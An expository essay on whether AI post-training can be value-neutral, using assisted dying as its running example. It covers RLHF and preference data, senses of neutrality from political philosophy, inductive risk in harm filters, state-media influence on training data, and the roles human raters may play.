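# Can AI Training Be Value-Neutral? Raters, Preference Data and Refusals

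## How does a model acquire values, and what could "neutral" mean?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies turn language models into chat assistants by training them further. People write example answers, other people compare the model's answers and pick the better one, and the company sets rules about what the model should decline to do. Engineers call this post-training, and it strongly influences how an assistant responds to questions about abortion, immigration or God. Developers often describe the result as neutral or balanced. Whether that is true depends on what "neutral" means. Political philosophers have argued for decades about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and they have found several meanings of the word, such that a state can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

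A model could respond to the prompt "Is assisted dying wrong?", where assisted dying means a doctor helping a patient who wants to die to do so, in at least three ways. It could decline, saying in a sentence or two that it takes no position on such matters. It could survey the main views without reaching a conclusion, citing relief from suffering and control over one's own death on one side, and the sanctity of life and the pressure on old or disabled people on the other. Or it could argue for a verdict, such as that assisted dying is permissible for a competent adult with a terminal illness. Which response a user gets depends on the steps below.

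### From predicting text to scoring it

Pre-training, the first stage, gradually adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next word well across a huge body of human writing. Values are already present at this point, in no particular order. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a pre-trained model tends to reproduce whatever patterns its data contain, including harmful and biased ones. Given the assisted-dying question, it might continue with a bishop's newspaper column, a forum quarrel or the next question on an ethics exam, since any of these could plausibly follow.

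Next, people write demonstrations, which are good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on them, again by predicting the next word. If the writers answer moral questions by surveying different views, the model becomes more likely to do the same.

After that, raters (the people a developer pays or recruits to judge responses) see two or more answers to one prompt and mark which is better. Their recorded choices are called preference data. Lambert gives two reasons for collecting comparisons in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on post-training. The first is that judging an answer is far easier than writing one. The second is that questions of taste have no correct answer that software can check, as a maths problem might, so developers rely on preferences instead. Software can't check an answer about assisted dying either.

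A reward model, usually a language model itself, turns those comparisons into a single score for any response. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function σ of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

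Suppose the survey scores 1.5 and the declining response scores 0.5. The difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that the survey wins 73% of the time. Adding ten points to both scores would not change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them.

Training works backwards, from choices to scores. It minimizes the sum, over all comparisons, of −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one), as Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) write in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*. When the survey scores 1 higher than the declining response, a rater who picks the survey adds 0.31 to the sum, and a rater who picks the declining response adds 1.31. Each dissenter also pulls harder on the scores than each member of the majority, so with 73 raters on one side and 27 on the other, the pulls balance at a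 gap of almost exactly 1.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. The whole procedure from ratings onward goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Left alone, this step can run off towards odd text that happens to score highly, so developers add a penalty for straying. In the form that Sahoo and colleagues give, training maximises

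$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they stood after the demonstrations, and β sets how much that movement costs. The ideal solution has a known form: multiply each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. With invented but reasonable numbers for the three responses, and pretending that they are the only ones possible, that gives:

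| Response | Score | Share before | Share after, β = 1 | Share after, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 0.5 | 40% | 24.9% | 1.8% |
| Surveys | 1.5 | 40% | 67.6% | 98.1% |
| Gives a verdict | 0.0 | 20% | 7.5% | 0.1% |

When raters split 73 to 27 between surveying and declining, training can produce an assistant that surveys 98% of the time. The raters didn't choose that rate, which follows from the value of β, a setting engineers pick mainly to keep training stable.

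Two common methods change parts of this sequence. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. As described above, a response's score corresponds to how much more probable training has made it, so DPO puts the model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of scores and trains the model directly on the comparisons. Because the preference data are the same, Coyne can extend nearly all of his analysis of human judgments in RLHF to DPO.

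In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges responses against a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model first drafts answers, criticises them against a principle and rewrites them, and the rewritten answers become training material. A model then compares pairs of responses and picks whichever fits the principles better. This shifts influence from raters to whoever writes the principles. A principle about respecting a person's autonomy, for example, would directly affect how the model answers questions about assisted dying.

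### Where people choose

Someone chooses the prompts, and the wording matters. "Is assisted dying wrong?", "Should dying patients have the right to end their suffering?" and "May doctors kill their patients?" all raise the same dispute, but they are likely to draw different ratings. Someone also chooses which candidate responses the raters see. If every sampled answer either surveys the opposing views or refuses, raters never get the chance to prefer one that takes a side, and the reward model has to extrapolate a score for that kind of answer.

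Coyne lists the decisions involved in choosing *raters*: how many to hire, what qualifications to ask for, whether to draw them at random or make the group representative, and whether to drop a rater who gives too many unexpected answers. Hospice nurses, philosophy students and disability campaigners could well rank the three responses differently.

Raters work from instructions. A rater told to pick the more helpful response may choose the verdict, since the user asked a yes-or-no question, but may prefer the response that declines if told to pick the less harmful one. According to Lambert, buyers and vendors of rating work agree on detailed instructions for every task, and these are not normally made public. One of the first exceptions was the full set that OpenAI released in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI later deleted the document, and Lambert recovered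 a copy.

The *answer scale* affects which preferences raters can record. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, in the style of the public comparison site LMArena, with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, which has no tie. A rater who thinks the survey and the verdict are equally good can say so on the five-point scale but has to invent a preference on the eight-point one. Most developers then reduce the answers to "chosen" and "rejected", so "slightly better" and "much better" count the same.

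When several raters judge one pair, the developer needs an *aggregation rule*. Coyne describes two basic options: pass on the majority's answer, or pass on the percentages. With the 73 to 27 split, the percentages produce the gap of about 1 computed above. The majority's answer records only that the survey won. Taken by itself, that record fits better the larger the gap becomes, and the formula sets no upper limit. (Which rule treats the 27 more fairly is a dispute of its own.)

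Finally, the *refusal policy* determines which requests a model declines and how. Developers can introduce it at almost any point, through the demonstrations, the raters' instructions, or a constitution. They have good reason to be careful about suicide, but because assisted dying is a closely related topic, a broadly worded rule about suicide could determine how the model responds to questions about assisted dying before raters compare any responses.

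A trained model's behavior is hard to trace back to any of these decisions. Lambert notes that the single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the influence of the rater's culture and the interface they used. A survey might get its 1.5 for being even-handed, or for being long and neatly formatted. He adds that outsiders cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions given to its raters, because commercial training is closed.

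### Four senses of neutrality

Most of the relevant vocabulary comes from John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993), which distinguishes neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Both philosophers were writing about governments, and a user can stop using an assistant far more easily than a citizen can avoid a tax. But the definitions still apply if we replace the state with a developer, a law with a training decision, and conceptions of the good (ideas of what makes a life worth living) with views about assisted dying.

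Neutrality of aim means not intending to favour any contested moral or political view. In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political theorist Patten says a state violates it by adopting a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful. This condition is hard to apply in practice because it concerns motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that officials' aims are not always visible and that officials may have several at once. The same is surely true of a company in which one team writes the rater instructions and another sets β.

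Neutrality of procedure means deciding by a rule that does not itself favour any of the views in dispute. Tossing a coin is the clearest example. Counting each rater's choice once, whatever they think of assisted dying, may also qualify. There is a much weaker case for calling an instruction to mark down any response that treats the question as settled neutral, since some parties to the dispute believe it is settled.

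Neutrality of justification requires that a developer's reasons for a choice not assume that one contested view of the good life is superior. In *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, Lowry (2011) argues that a justification fails this test if it depends on claims about the good that some reasonable members of society reject. Writers do not always separate this sense from the previous one. Patten notes that what the philosopher Richard Arneson called "procedure" is roughly what Patten calls "justification". The distinction is useful for a training pipeline because a developer can defend an even-handed voting rule with a partisan reason.

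Neutrality of effect means leaving the relative strength of competing views unchanged. Patten's version adds "relative to an appropriate baseline", so a claim of neutral effect means little until someone states the baseline, which could be no assistant at all, last year's assistant, or a library.

Raz's distinctions, as Iwasa (2010) sets them out in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, make this last sense more precise. Raz counts someone as neutral only if they could affect the parties' fortunes and they help or hinder each party equally. Their neutrality is principled if they act as they do because the effect is equal, and by-product if the equality is accidental. The requirement may cover only people's chances of living by the ideals they already hold, or it may extend to which ideals they come to adopt. It may also be narrow, covering only what the parties want because of their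 conflict, or comprehensive, covering everything relevant to the conflict. An assistant that refuses to write campaign speeches for either side, but explains palliative care to anyone who asks, could at most claim narrow neutrality.

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to survey the views on assisted dying. The developer does not want to sway opinion either way and counts every rater equally, so it satisfies neutrality of aim, and its voting rule has a fair claim to neutrality of procedure. Suppose also that most users in some country think assisted dying is wrong and have rarely heard the case for allowing it. The survey gives both sides equal space, and some of those users change their minds. On the smaller of Raz's two scopes, little has happened, because people who still oppose assisted dying can live by their view exactly as before. On the larger one, the assistant has strengthened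 one side, so neutrality of effect fails. Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, gives a similar example from law. A dress code that bars all religious headgear can be free of any intent to discriminate and still fall hardest on members of minority religions.

The developer's justification can change while the model stays the same. Asked why the assistant surveys views on assisted dying, the developer might answer that people of every opinion use it and a survey is useful to all of them. That reason doesn't depend on ranking one idea of a good life above another. Or the developer might answer that adults ought to decide for themselves how their lives end. That view is respectable, and it is also one of the main premises of the case for assisted dying. The model's parameters and outputs are the same in both cases, but one side of the debate rejects the second reason. So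 no test of the finished model can establish that the justification or aim is neutral. Evidence about those has to come from the developer's intentions and statements.

A verdict can also pass some of these tests. Patten imagines legislators who establish a state church without believing its religion is true, only because association with the majority faith will make the government more effective. Their aim and justification are both neutral, but the state has plainly taken a side. Similarly, a developer with no opinion on assisted dying might find that most of its customers like to hear that it is permissible, and train its assistant to argue for that view to everyone who asks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some defenders of neutrality could respond by also forbidding the promotion of one view as a means to a neutral end. The developer would fail this stricter test,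 though it passes under the plain definitions of neutral aim and justification.

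## Is strict neutrality possible in principle?

Some writers argue that nobody can be fully neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) make this case about AI systems in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, where neutrality means not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Philosophers of science had already reached a related conclusion about research, because scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough and use words such as "wellbeing" that contain an evaluation. A developer who trains a model to be "harmless" faces both problems.

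### The missing neutral point

Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality is itself a position, because it affirms values such as tolerance and civility. A survey of views on assisted dying presents it as a question on which decent people differ. Someone who believes assisted dying is murder may not want the other side to get equal space, just as most people would not want a balanced survey of views on slavery. The survey leaves the moral question open, but it conflicts with this person's view of how the question should be discussed.

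This does rule out neutrality towards every possible view, since some views reject even-handedness. But Rawls, whom Fisher and colleagues cite for the point, did not think it ruled out every kind of neutrality. In *Political Liberalism* he held that a state can encourage tolerance and civility and still be neutral in aim, because people need those virtues to cooperate on fair terms, whatever their religion or philosophy. A Catholic and a utilitarian can both value tolerance, for different reasons. A developer can give the same answer if it admits that it aims to be neutral only among views that accept tolerance. Rawls did give up neutrality of effect. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, report that he thought it impossible to achieve and futile to attempt, since schools and other institutions inevitably make the social climate more favourable to some views than to others.

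Fisher and colleagues also point out that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are political views too. For example, a law that allows assisted dying only for patients with a few months to live lies between a total ban and a right for any adult who asks, but it is still a substantive position that people at either end can reject. Iwasa makes a related argument about policies that would be equally distant from everyone's preferences. If three groups are at 0, 4 and 10 on a line, the only point equally far from 0 and 10 is 5, which is just 1 away from the group at 4. The same problem arises for any three groups at different points on a line. People can also dispute where the line ends, and the middle depends on that. It is 5 if opinion runs from 0 to 10, but 3 in a country where opinion runs only from 0 to 6.

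A moderate verdict isn't neutral merely because it is moderate, since it still takes a position between the extremes. This objection is weaker against a survey of views, which takes no such position. But someone still has to decide which views the survey includes and how much space each one gets, so a milder form of the objection remains.

In the same paper, Fisher and colleagues also argue that inaction favours whichever side is already stronger, which bears mainly on refusals. Two of their other arguments prove less than they claim. One is that nobody can properly evaluate neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and true intentions are hidden. But a developer could still have a neutral aim that no outsider can verify. The other is that a model's output is partly random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a one-sided answer on a particular occasion. But a coin toss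 is fair even though each toss lands on one side, and a model's procedure can be neutral in the same way, though this might not reassure a user who asks only once.

### Deciding when the evidence is enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one therefore has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Heather Douglas (2000, 2009) extended the argument to earlier stages of research. According to Dung's summary in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, she holds that choices about methods, the description of data and the interpretation of results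 also affect whether scientists are more likely to accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one. Philosophers call the chance of such errors *inductive risk*.

A filter that flags harmful responses faces exactly this problem. Let *p* be the probability that a response is harmful, $c_{fp}$ the cost of flagging a harmless response (a false positive, or false alarm), and $c_{fn}$ the cost of letting a harmful one through (a false negative, or miss). Flagging the response has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_{fp}$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,c_{fn}$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

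$$p\,c_{fn} > (1-p)\,c_{fp}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c_{fp}}{c_{fp}+c_{fn}}$$

The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.8 if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss.

Suppose the filter scores 300 responses about assisted dying. It gives 100 of them a 5% probability of being harmful, another 100 a 30% probability and the last 100 a 70% probability, and these estimates are accurate. The table gives the less serious kind of error a weight of 1.

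| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a false alarm is 4 times as bad | Cost if both are equally bad | Cost if a miss is 9 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 945 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 35 | 155 | 65 | 345 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 405 | 105 | 145 |

Each threshold gives the lowest weighted error under the weights that produced it. Moving from 0.5 to 0.1 prevents 30 misses but causes 70 more false alarms, and the developer could not determine whether that is a good trade by collecting more data about the responses.

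Choosing a threshold of 0.5 because it is halfway still involves a value judgment, because 0.5 is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. In general, choosing a threshold *t* means treating a miss as (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. An engineer who sets the threshold to 0.2 is treating a miss as four times as bad, perhaps without ever thinking about it.

If the filter only reported a probability, somebody would still have to decide whether to block the response, and that decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Rudner anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities, and answered that stating a probability of 0.3 also means accepting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. His answer is a bit too quick, since an estimate with a realistic margin of error depends much less on how bad mistakes would be than a yes or a no does. Raters face the same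 choice as the filter when they are told to mark harmful answers and are only fairly sure that an answer is harmful. So do companies deciding whether a system is safe enough to release. Dung notes that wrongly believing a system to be aligned (to pursue the goals its designers intended) may often be worse than the opposite error.

Inductive risk makes a verdict of "harmful" value-laden, but not necessarily partisan. Almost everyone agrees that helping someone make a nerve agent is worse than wrongly turning away a chemistry student, so a low threshold for refusing such requests relies on a value judgment without taking a side in a live moral dispute. People do disagree about explaining how patients travel to Switzerland for an assisted death. Those who think the practice is murder will regard answering as a grave error, while those who think it is a right will regard refusing as one. Setting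 any threshold means weighing these two errors, and how to weigh them is part of the dispute, so neutrality of procedure fails. Neutrality of aim can survive, for instance if the developer only wants to avoid lawsuits.

### Evaluations inside the words

More evidence would reduce inductive risk, and perfect evidence would remove it. Even then, two raters who agreed on everything a response will cause could disagree about whether it is harmful, because one thinks a peaceful death at a patient's own request is a harm and the other doesn't.

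In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova defines a *mixed claim* as an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation in which at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential or political value judgment. "Long commutes reduce wellbeing" is a mixed claim because someone has to decide what wellbeing is before measuring it. Dung argues that "this training made the model more aligned" is also a mixed claim.

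His best example is about helpfulness. Suppose that long, careful answers often help people more than their ratings suggest, because they are rewarding but take time and concentration to read. Training on ratings would then make models less helpful than researchers report. On this view of helpfulness, the finding that RLHF works well could be false, even with the same ratings. So a value judgment about what counts as helpful affects what researchers can truthfully say about a training method, as well as how they label its output.

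Dung concludes that alignment research is *strongly* value-laden, meaning that values play a larger part in it than in most sciences. His reasons are that the field is full of uncertainty, that mixed claims are central to it, and that its results influence which systems companies release and may influence what governments regulate. He allows for exceptions, such as basic work on the internals of very simple systems. His manuscript had not gone through peer review, and his evidence about what researchers write is limited. He checked the abstracts of the empirical studies he cites and found none that labelled an assumption as ethical, but he says that confirming the pattern would take a full literature review.

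Calling a response "harmless" is therefore a value judgment, unlike calling it "shorter than 200 words". As with inductive risk, whether a definition of harm is also partisan depends on who rejects it. A definition limited to physical injury inflicted on people against their will would get wide agreement, and a developer could defend it without ranking one idea of the good life above another, but it would leave out much of what companies want their models to avoid.

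### Can the method stay out of ethics?

Engineers reply that the values come from the feedback and that the training method has none of its own. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) took this position in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, where they argued for training systems with reward models and claimed that the approach is agnostic about the ethical paradigm, the user's preferences, and the legal or social framework.

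There are good arguments that the training method itself is neutral between values. The Bradley-Terry formula contains no moral concepts, and if every rater reversed every choice, the same code would train the model in the opposite direction. Leike and colleagues also give a simple proof that a suitable reward function exists. They consider the set of all courses of behaviour that avoid the safety problems on their list. As long as the set isn't empty, some reward function will keep a perfectly trained system within it, for example one that rewards only behaviour in the set. The proof doesn't depend on who drew up the set, so it applies equally to one drawn up by a bishop or a utilitarian.

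However, the claim depends on the developer being able to supply enough feedback, and Leike and colleagues say that how much is enough might depend on the values in question. That wouldn't matter with unlimited feedback, but a developer limited to 50,000 comparisons would probably have more success teaching "never describe a method of suicide" than "help people whose wish to die is settled and free of pressure".

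Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cautiously doubts what he calls the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, and so does act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest happiness. Other moral theories fit reinforcement learning less easily, such as those that require only that people have *enough* of certain goods, or those that treat rights as limits that no amount of benefit can outweigh.

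Gabriel's worry needs some adjusting for chat assistants. A rater can give top marks to an answer because it respects someone's rights, so maximising a score need not mean maximising happiness. Absolute prohibitions are a bit harder to capture. Because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is never zero, ideal training can make a forbidden answer extremely rare but not impossible. That might satisfy most believers in rights, but they should be more bothered that a "rejected" label doesn't distinguish an impermissible answer from a merely worse one.

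In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) list assumptions that RLHF inherited from older fields, including that anybody's preferences and goals can be quantified and measured. Someone who believes that no amount of relief can be weighed against the sanctity of life rejects this assumption, and so disagrees with the method before training starts. The method is therefore neutral only among views that a score can express. Lambert and colleagues add that whoever builds an application with RLHF has to specify its ethics and take responsibility for whose preferences count and how much.

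Leike and colleagues would not disagree, because their paper deals with one system and one user and leaves aside whose preferences to use and how to combine them. Within the limits above, their argument supports the claim that the algorithm is procedurally neutral. It does not support the same claim by a company that applies the algorithm to the judgments of raters the company has selected and instructed.

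The company also cannot avoid those choices by relying on data. Gabriel considers methods that infer people's values from their behaviour instead of using written principles. Someone still has to decide whose behaviour to learn from, and whether to leave out people who are clearly unethical. People can also be mistaken, so we cannot tell what they ought to choose from their choices alone. Gabriel still keeps the simple thesis as a goal. He would like AI technology to be compatible with many sets of values, and thinks developers may have to design for this deliberately.

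### Saying "if"

The philosopher Gregor Betz defends value-free science by arguing that researchers can put the disputed value into a condition. "This training made the model more harmless" becomes "if *harmless* means what these raters marked as harmless, this training made the model more harmless". People who disagree about assisted dying can check the second sentence against the same evidence. Betz would treat inductive risk the same way, by moving every uncertain assumption into the "if". Uwe Peters uses a similar argument against Alexandrova. He says that once the value judgment is in the condition, it only influences which topics people study, and that nobody ever denied values do that.

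Dung more or less grants that this could work in principle, but he complains that alignment researchers don't do it consistently. His main example is the 2022 study in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used RLHF to train a helpful and harmless assistant. They let the raters interpret both words and acknowledged that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would be useful in deciding how a model should behave, but then reported their main results without the condition. Dung also objects on practical grounds that if values come in at nearly every step, the conditions become too numerous and interconnected for anyone to follow, and deciding which alternatives to mention requires a further value judgment.

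The practical objection seems manageable, since researchers can state the two or three assumptions that matter most, and Dung himself recommends doing this for important assumptions that are hard to settle. Betz's reply largely succeeds as a defence of research, but it is much weaker as a defence of a product. A paper's conclusions can remain conditional on its assumptions, whereas an assistant that answers a question about assisted dying has to act on one definition of harm. If the developer let users pick the definition in a settings menu, the developer would still have to choose the options and the default.

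Neutrality of justification holds up better than the other senses because it allows value judgments in training and restricts only the reasons a developer gives for them. The arguments from inductive risk and mixed claims show that developers need values, but not that those values must be contested. Gabriel proposes something similar. He thinks the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, and that this doesn't require identifying the true moral theory first. Neutrality of justification is weakest in disputes like the one about assisted dying, where a developer may not find a definition of harm that both sides accept.

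### More neutral than what?

Perhaps it is a mistake to require strict neutrality. Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues adopt this idea. They argue that true neutrality is out of reach and propose eight ways to approximate it. This step is reasonable, just as people have good reasons to prefer a more accurate scale even though no scale is perfectly accurate.

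Dai and Xiao describe an encouraging parallel from research on fair algorithms. Mathematicians have proved that three common measures of fairness between groups cannot all be satisfied at once unless predictions are perfect or the predicted outcome is equally common in each group. But in tests on 18 real-world datasets, Bell and colleagues allowed small disparities and found many models that came close on all three measures. So a proof that exact equality is impossible may not rule out near-equality.

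The parallel is limited because nobody can calculate a developer's aim the way anyone with the data can calculate those fairness measures. Degrees of neutrality are also easier to compare within one sense of the term than across several. If an assistant used to argue for one side of the assisted dying debate in 10% of its answers and now does so in 2%, it has become more even-handed. It is much less clear whether a refusal is more neutral than a survey of views. Like neutrality of effect, Raz's test of equal help needs a baseline.

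### An untouched model as the baseline

After pre-training, before anyone has rated or instructed it, a model only continues text, so its apparent opinion depends heavily on the words it is given. This is a practical problem for the argument that such a model must be neutral because developers add values in post-training.

A larger problem is the text the model is trained on. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, presents six studies of how governments that control the press affect chatbots they don't own. (Margaret Roberts worked on both this paper and Fisher and colleagues'.) In Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026), Waight complained that people talk about AI "as if it learns from the internet in some neutral way".

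The team first compared the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, with two sources of what they call state-coordinated media: about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of wording with one of these sources. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have collected most of the material.

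Commercial companies do not disclose their training data, so the team tested indirectly whether it included state-coordinated media. They gave several commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of such media. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of general Chinese web text.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave extra pre-training to Llama 2 13b, whose parameters are available to researchers. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. All three then went through the same standard post-training in English. Almost 80% of the time, a version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles answered Chinese questions about Chinese politics more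 favourably to the government than the original model did. The other two kinds of text also pushed answers in that direction, but less. This comparison matters because Chinese-language writing might be friendlier to China for reasons unrelated to the state.

The team also put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated into one language, and judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, which is what guessing would give. Another test covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to give more favourable answers about the government in the local language than in English.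 The companies had essentially retired the models in the article by the day it was published, so the team reran the analyses on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, and reports in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the findings hold.

The comparison between countries is a correlation, as Waight and colleagues say, and the Llama experiment may overstate the effect, because recently added text influences a model more. But asking one model the same question in two languages keeps the developer constant, which is an advantage over comparisons between companies. According to *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a model's region of origin affects its training data, languages and moderation policies together, and outsiders have trouble separating these factors.

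None of these experiments tested a model without post-training, so they provide only indirect evidence about one. But the Llama versions differed only in their pre-training text, and that was enough to change the political slant of their answers. A model without post-training therefore fails neutrality of effect when compared with a model trained on other text. It might pass neutrality of aim, since its developer may never have thought about Chinese politics. That is a weak defence when a government wrote some of the training text to persuade people.

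Text shaped by a powerful institution isn't always misleading. In a smaller case study, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health communication also influences what models say about vaccination schedules, which many people would welcome. A developer who filters out a government's propaganda but keeps its vaccine advice is making a value judgment, and so is one who leaves both in. The gap between languages also makes it hard to identify an untouched baseline. When a model describes the same government more favorably in Chinese than in English, there is no single starting point from which to measure a later tilt, and the study gives no reason to treat the English answer as neutral.

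## Whose judgment is a rater supposed to supply?

Pre-training text already gives a model political leanings, so raters never start with a neutral model, and the developer has to decide whose judgment they should supply. Suppose a rater compares two responses to a question about assisted dying, one that surveys the different views and one that declines to answer, and picks the survey. She might be guessing what the developer's staff would pick (extension), reporting what she knows (evidence), or voting on how the assistant should behave (authority). Coyne distinguishes these three roles and argues that developers seldom make clear which one they have given their raters.

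In the *extension* role, raters apply the developer's judgment to cases that its staff have no time to examine. If the staff later think a rater chose wrongly, they have no reason to keep her choice, because they only wanted her to judge as they would.

In the *evidence* role, a rater's choice gives the developer a reason to believe something. That may be a fact about the response, such as whether it describes the law on assisted dying correctly, or a fact about opinion, such as whether most people in a country would find it one-sided. The developer can disagree with the raters, but ignoring them altogether would be irrational, like ignoring a credible witness.

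In the *authority* role, raters make the decision, and the developer has a reason to follow it because of who they are, even if it thinks they are mistaken. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". He suggests that they need to be a random or representative sample of the population, and that the developer probably also has to consent to their having this power.

### What each role requires

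The role affects whom a developer should hire, what it should ask them, how it should check their work and what it should do when they disagree. Applied to assisted dying, Coyne's recommendations look roughly like this:

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | How to check | When raters split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the staff would | "Which response best fits company policy?" | Compare with the staff's own answers | Treat it as error and take the majority |
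| Evidence about facts | Doctors and lawyers | "Given what you know, is this correct?" | See whether raters agree with one another | Usually take the majority |
| Evidence about opinion | A cross-section of the public, or people who know its views well | "Would most people find this one-sided?" | Use neither check | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | "Should the assistant give responses like this?" | Use neither check | Find a rule that is fair to both sides |

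A palliative-care doctor is a good person to check what a response says about prognosis, but her training gives her no special right to decide whether an assistant should argue for assisted dying. A panel of doctors would therefore be a poor choice for the authority role. A random sample of the public has the opposite problem, because many of them won't know the law. If nine raters judge a fact independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time, as Condorcet's jury theorem predicts. But if a shared misconception lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, the majority's accuracy falls to about 27%.

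The case for a diverse pool also depends on the raters' role. A disabled rater may notice that a survey of views treats needing help with washing as an obvious reason to want to die. A developer looking for problems like this needs some disabled raters, but their share of the pool need not match their share of the population. Proportions do matter if the developer is holding something like a vote. When the role is extension, Coyne says complaints about an unrepresentative pool are "simply misplaced", because the developer wants raters to apply only its own judgment.

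Agreement between raters is a sign of good work only if there is a single right answer. Suppose 73% of the public prefers the survey and 27% prefers the response that declines. Two people drawn at random will agree about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). A developer who wants to know public opinion but requires 75% agreement is asking for raters who agree more often than the public does.

A screening test can do the same damage earlier. Suppose a company tests candidates on 100 comparisons that its staff have already judged. In 30 of them, one response surveys the arguments about assisted dying and the other declines to answer, and the staff always prefer the survey. Candidates' standards match the staff's on the other 70, and all candidates are equally careful, following their own standards 90% of the time. A candidate who shares the staff's preference for surveys will agree with them on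 about 90 comparisons. A candidate who thinks an assistant should decline will agree on about 63 of the 70 and 3 of the 30, or about 66 in total.

With a cutoff of 75, the company keeps the first candidate and drops the second. If 27% of candidates think an assistant should decline, almost none of them will reach the final pool. That is a good result for extension, because those people would have misreported the staff's view. For the authority role or for evidence about opinion it is a disaster, since the company has thrown away the disagreement it needed to record. (If only ten of the 100 comparisons concerned assisted dying, the dissenter would score 82 and pass, so the damage depends on how much of the test is contested.)

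### Four projects from 2022

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the clearest example of extension. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues wrote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They hired about 40 contractors after screening candidates in four ways. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers looked for 75% agreement with their own labels and rankings. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, where the researchers looked for a mark of 6 out of 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers treated the cutoffs as soft and made the final choice subjectively.

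After hiring the raters, the researchers wrote them detailed instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so a rater could follow the instructions and still prefer different responses at different stages. They also told raters to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why the model hedged even on simple questions. Under that instruction, raters could prefer a response that surveyed views on assisted dying even if most of them had firm opinions about it.

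It isn't clear that the screening made these raters think alike. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate, unscreened group from the same vendors agreed 77.3% of the time. But only about 1% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment, so we can learn little from these figures about questions like assisted dying.

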